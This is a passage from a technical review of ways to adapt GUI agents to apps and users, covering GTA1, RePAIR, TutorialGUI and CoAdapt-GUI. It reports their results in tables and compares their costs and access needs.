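Reinforcement learning avoids the problem with digits because it can reward any click that lands inside the button. GTA1-7B was made by training UI-TARS-1.5 this way, and it found nearly twice as many targets as UI-TARS-1.5 when following GUI-Perturbed's relational instructions. This suggests that models learn spatial relations better from rewards than from worked examples, but GTA1-7B was also trained on additional data, which may explain the improvement.

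GTA1's additional data came from the same five public datasets as the 25,000 ordinary examples in the fine-tuning experiment, where supervised training brought no improvement. The data alone are therefore less likely to explain GTA1's lead. But the two experiments may have used different examples from those datasets, in different amounts, and the supervised training updated only a tiny adapter. Training two copies of UI-TARS-1.5 on identical examples, one with rewards and one with correct answers, would separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

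### How RePAIR compares users

Using PAIR, Park and colleagues found that agents often chose the wrong item from a user's own posts, songs or chats. They designed RePAIR to address this weakness by applying reinforcement learning to whole tasks.

Qwen3-VL-8B first went through ordinary supervised training on 477 correct demonstrations in the simulated phones of eight invented users. RePAIR then had the model practice on the same phones. The model attempted each task twice on each of two users' phones, which gave a group of four runs. Each subgoal involving personal content earned a reward of 1 if the run achieved it and 0 if not. RePAIR then subtracted the group's average reward for that subgoal from each run's reward and divided the result by the standard deviation.

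Park and colleagues give a small example with two subgoals. The first two runs are for one user and the last two are for another.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, first subgoal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After adjustment | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward, second subgoal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After adjustment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for the run | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

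For the first subgoal, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a success becomes (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 and a failure becomes −1. Every run achieved the second subgoal, so it gives no reason to prefer one run over another and counts as zero. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in runs 1 and 2 and less likely to act as it did in runs 3 and 4.

In this example, if the second user's list was harder to search, the model may have acted as sensibly in runs 3 and 4 as in the others, but training still discourages what it did. The comparison is more informative when the two runs for the same user have different outcomes.

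### What RePAIR improved

The table shows results for ten users whose phones the model had not practiced on.

| Measure | Original model | After demonstrations | After RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 47.5% | 55.1% | 64.5% |
| Kinds of task completed for all ten users | 22.5% | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| Subgoals completed, shared content | 74.6% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Subgoals completed, personal content | 67.6% | 71.9% | 77.7% |

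The demonstrations mostly taught the model how to navigate the apps. They raised success by almost 18 points on screens that look the same for everyone, but by only about 4 points on screens with personal content, and they didn't make the model more consistent across users. RePAIR improved both consistency and success on screens with personal content more than the demonstrations did.

Practicing with a variety of users seems to have been essential. With the same number of practice runs, having eight users instead of one raised task success by 8.6 points. The model that practiced with only one user must therefore have completed about 55.9% of the tasks, hardly more than before RePAIR. Doubling the practice lowered success when there were two or five users, but raised it by 1.8 points when there were eight. A model that keeps practicing on a few people's phones may start to overfit to them.

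The gain was shown only for new users, since training and testing used the same ten apps and 30 task templates. It may also be somewhat inflated, because Park and colleagues chose practice tasks on which earlier models had succeeded for some of the ten test users and failed for others. This concentrated practice on tasks where test results had room to improve, which is why they call the study exploratory. The demonstrations also used only instructions that name the target, whereas about three-quarters of the tasks chosen for RePAIR describe it indirectly, so some of the improvement may come from practice with descriptions rather than from comparing users.

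### Turning tutorials into tested instructions

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and give it instructions for the app it has to use. TutorialGUI, by Fu and colleagues, prepares such instructions from official tutorials. A model reads a tutorial and extracts knowledge cards, which explain concepts and controls, and skills, which are procedures. Each skill includes a goal, the conditions it needs, the values a user can change and the expected result.

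Tutorials often skip steps that seem obvious to people, so TutorialGUI tries each skill up to three times in the real program. In another check, a model compares the result with the expected one. TutorialGUI discards the skills that fail and rewrites those that work to match the steps that succeeded. It then looks for related operations that the tutorial doesn't cover. For example, after learning to give a molecule a solid surface in ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, it might try making the surface transparent or dotted. It tests these new skills in the same way.

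When an agent later receives a task, it can choose at most two skills and one card. Fu and colleagues tested this on 169 tasks in six scientific programs.

| Model | Without help | With TutorialGUI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.9% | 48.2% | 28.3 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 9.2% | 24.3% | 15.1 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.4% | 45.3% | 15.0 points |

The average gain was 19.45 points, but most of GPT-5.5's improvement depended on going beyond the tutorials. It completed 25.9% of tasks with the cards and untested procedures, and 29.9% after the procedures were tested. The rest of the gain came from newly discovered skills, which expanded the library from 467 tested skills to 997.

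The cards alone gave 32.4%, better than the cards combined with either set of procedures from the tutorials. Incomplete instructions may therefore be worse than none. When the library lacked the right procedure, the agent may have followed one that looked similar instead.

The gains also varied by program. In GRASS GIS, a mapping program, GPT-5.5 rose from 12.7% to 49.0%, but Qwen3.8-Max fell from 17.6% to 14.7% with the same library. In Lean 4, which checks mathematical proofs, no model gained more than 4 points, probably because learning the interface is not the main difficulty in writing a proof.

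The skills work for more than the examples in the tutorials. When the researchers reran 349 of them with new values, such as a different formula to plot, the check gave the same result as before in 97.7% of cases. But a skill for ChimeraX doesn't work in GRASS GIS, so the system must repeat the process for every program. A redesign of a program could also make the steps wrong. The researchers didn't test this, because they used the same version of each program for learning and testing.

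Training can achieve similar results. Fu and colleagues cite ScaleCUA, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to operate computers, which averaged 55.2% across the six programs. GPT-5.5 with TutorialGUI scored higher in three and ScaleCUA in the other three, including Lean 4. The test conditions differ too much to say which approach is better overall.

The study didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Written instructions would be the easiest of these remedies for outsiders to try on them because they don't require changing the model.

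### Adapting the notes and the model together

*CoAdapt-GUI* combines written notes with training. An agent practices in an app it hasn't seen before, and a program scores each attempt. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compares successful and failed attempts and revises the notes. The same attempts are used to train a small LoRA adapter. The notes and the adapter don't change during the test.

The agent can also start with notes from other apps in the same category, such as finance or productivity. A filter removes app names, button labels and screen positions from these notes because those details could mislead the agent in a new app. It keeps the general procedure, common mistakes and ways to check that the task is done.

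The researchers tested five versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on new apps, using types of tasks that the agent had not practiced.

| Version | All new apps | Apps from familiar categories | Apps from new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes or practice | 38.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| Notes from other apps, no practice | 43.3% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| Practice changes only the model | 40.0% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Practice changes only the notes | 48.1% | 63.9% | 31.4% |
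| Practice changes both | 52.9% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

The second row shows that some knowledge carries over from one app to another. Notes from similar apps added 9 points before the agent had taken any steps in the new app.

Changing only the model didn't help. That version started with the same notes from other apps as the version in the second row and scored 3 points lower after practice. Practice did help in the new apps that Gu and colleagues used, but their test repeated the types of task the model had practiced. This contrast suggests that their model mostly learned the tasks, though the two experiments also used different models and apps.

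Practice that changed the notes helped with both repeated and new types of task, perhaps because a written procedure is easier to apply to a related task. Better notes can also make training possible. In Chrome, every attempt failed for the first 11 rounds, so there was nothing to reward until revised notes produced the first partial success.

Changing both scored 4.8 points higher than changing only the notes, but with only 105 test runs, that is about five more successes. In the 51 runs with apps from new categories, changing both led to only two or three more successes than at the starting point. Some of the "new" task types are also close to the practiced ones. For example, the agent practiced switching Bluetooth on and off, and was tested on doing the same with Wi-Fi.

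### Cost, access and forgetting

The remedies make different demands, and the studies measure cost in different ways.

| Remedy | Reported cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clocks (Choi and colleagues) | About 64 GPU-hours per training run | Images with correct answers |
| RePAIR | 477 demonstrations and 620 practice runs | Simulated apps that reset, and a program that scores each step |
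| TutorialGUI | About 123 million tokens to test and discover skills in six programs | Tutorials and a working copy of each program |
| CoAdapt-GUI | 9 to 10 GPU-hours per app | An app that resets, and practice tasks with automatic scoring |

Fine-tuning on a general skill is done once for all later uses, whereas TutorialGUI and CoAdapt-GUI need more compute for each new app. Ten GPU-hours is reasonable for an accounting program that a company uses every day, but hard to justify for a website that someone visits once.

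Access to a safe place to practice may be a bigger obstacle than cost. An agent that practices in a real account could send messages, spend money or delete files, and it may see private information. CoAdapt-GUI therefore practices only in simulated phones that return to their starting state. Many companies could set up a test copy of their own software, but a user couldn't do this with a bank's website. CoAdapt-GUI also needs practice tasks that a program can score. TutorialGUI avoids this requirement by having a model check each result.

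A model can forget skills it already had when it is trained on new examples, as UI-TARS-1.5 apparently did on ScreenSpot-v2 after three passes through the altered screens. LoRA makes this reversible because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a separate adapter, which an operator can switch off. A company could keep one adapter for each app, though the agent would then have to load the right one. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, so developers usually need to keep a copy of the old model and test the new one on tasks the old one could do.

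Written instructions leave the model's other skills intact. When a wrong one misleads the agent, a person can find it and delete it.
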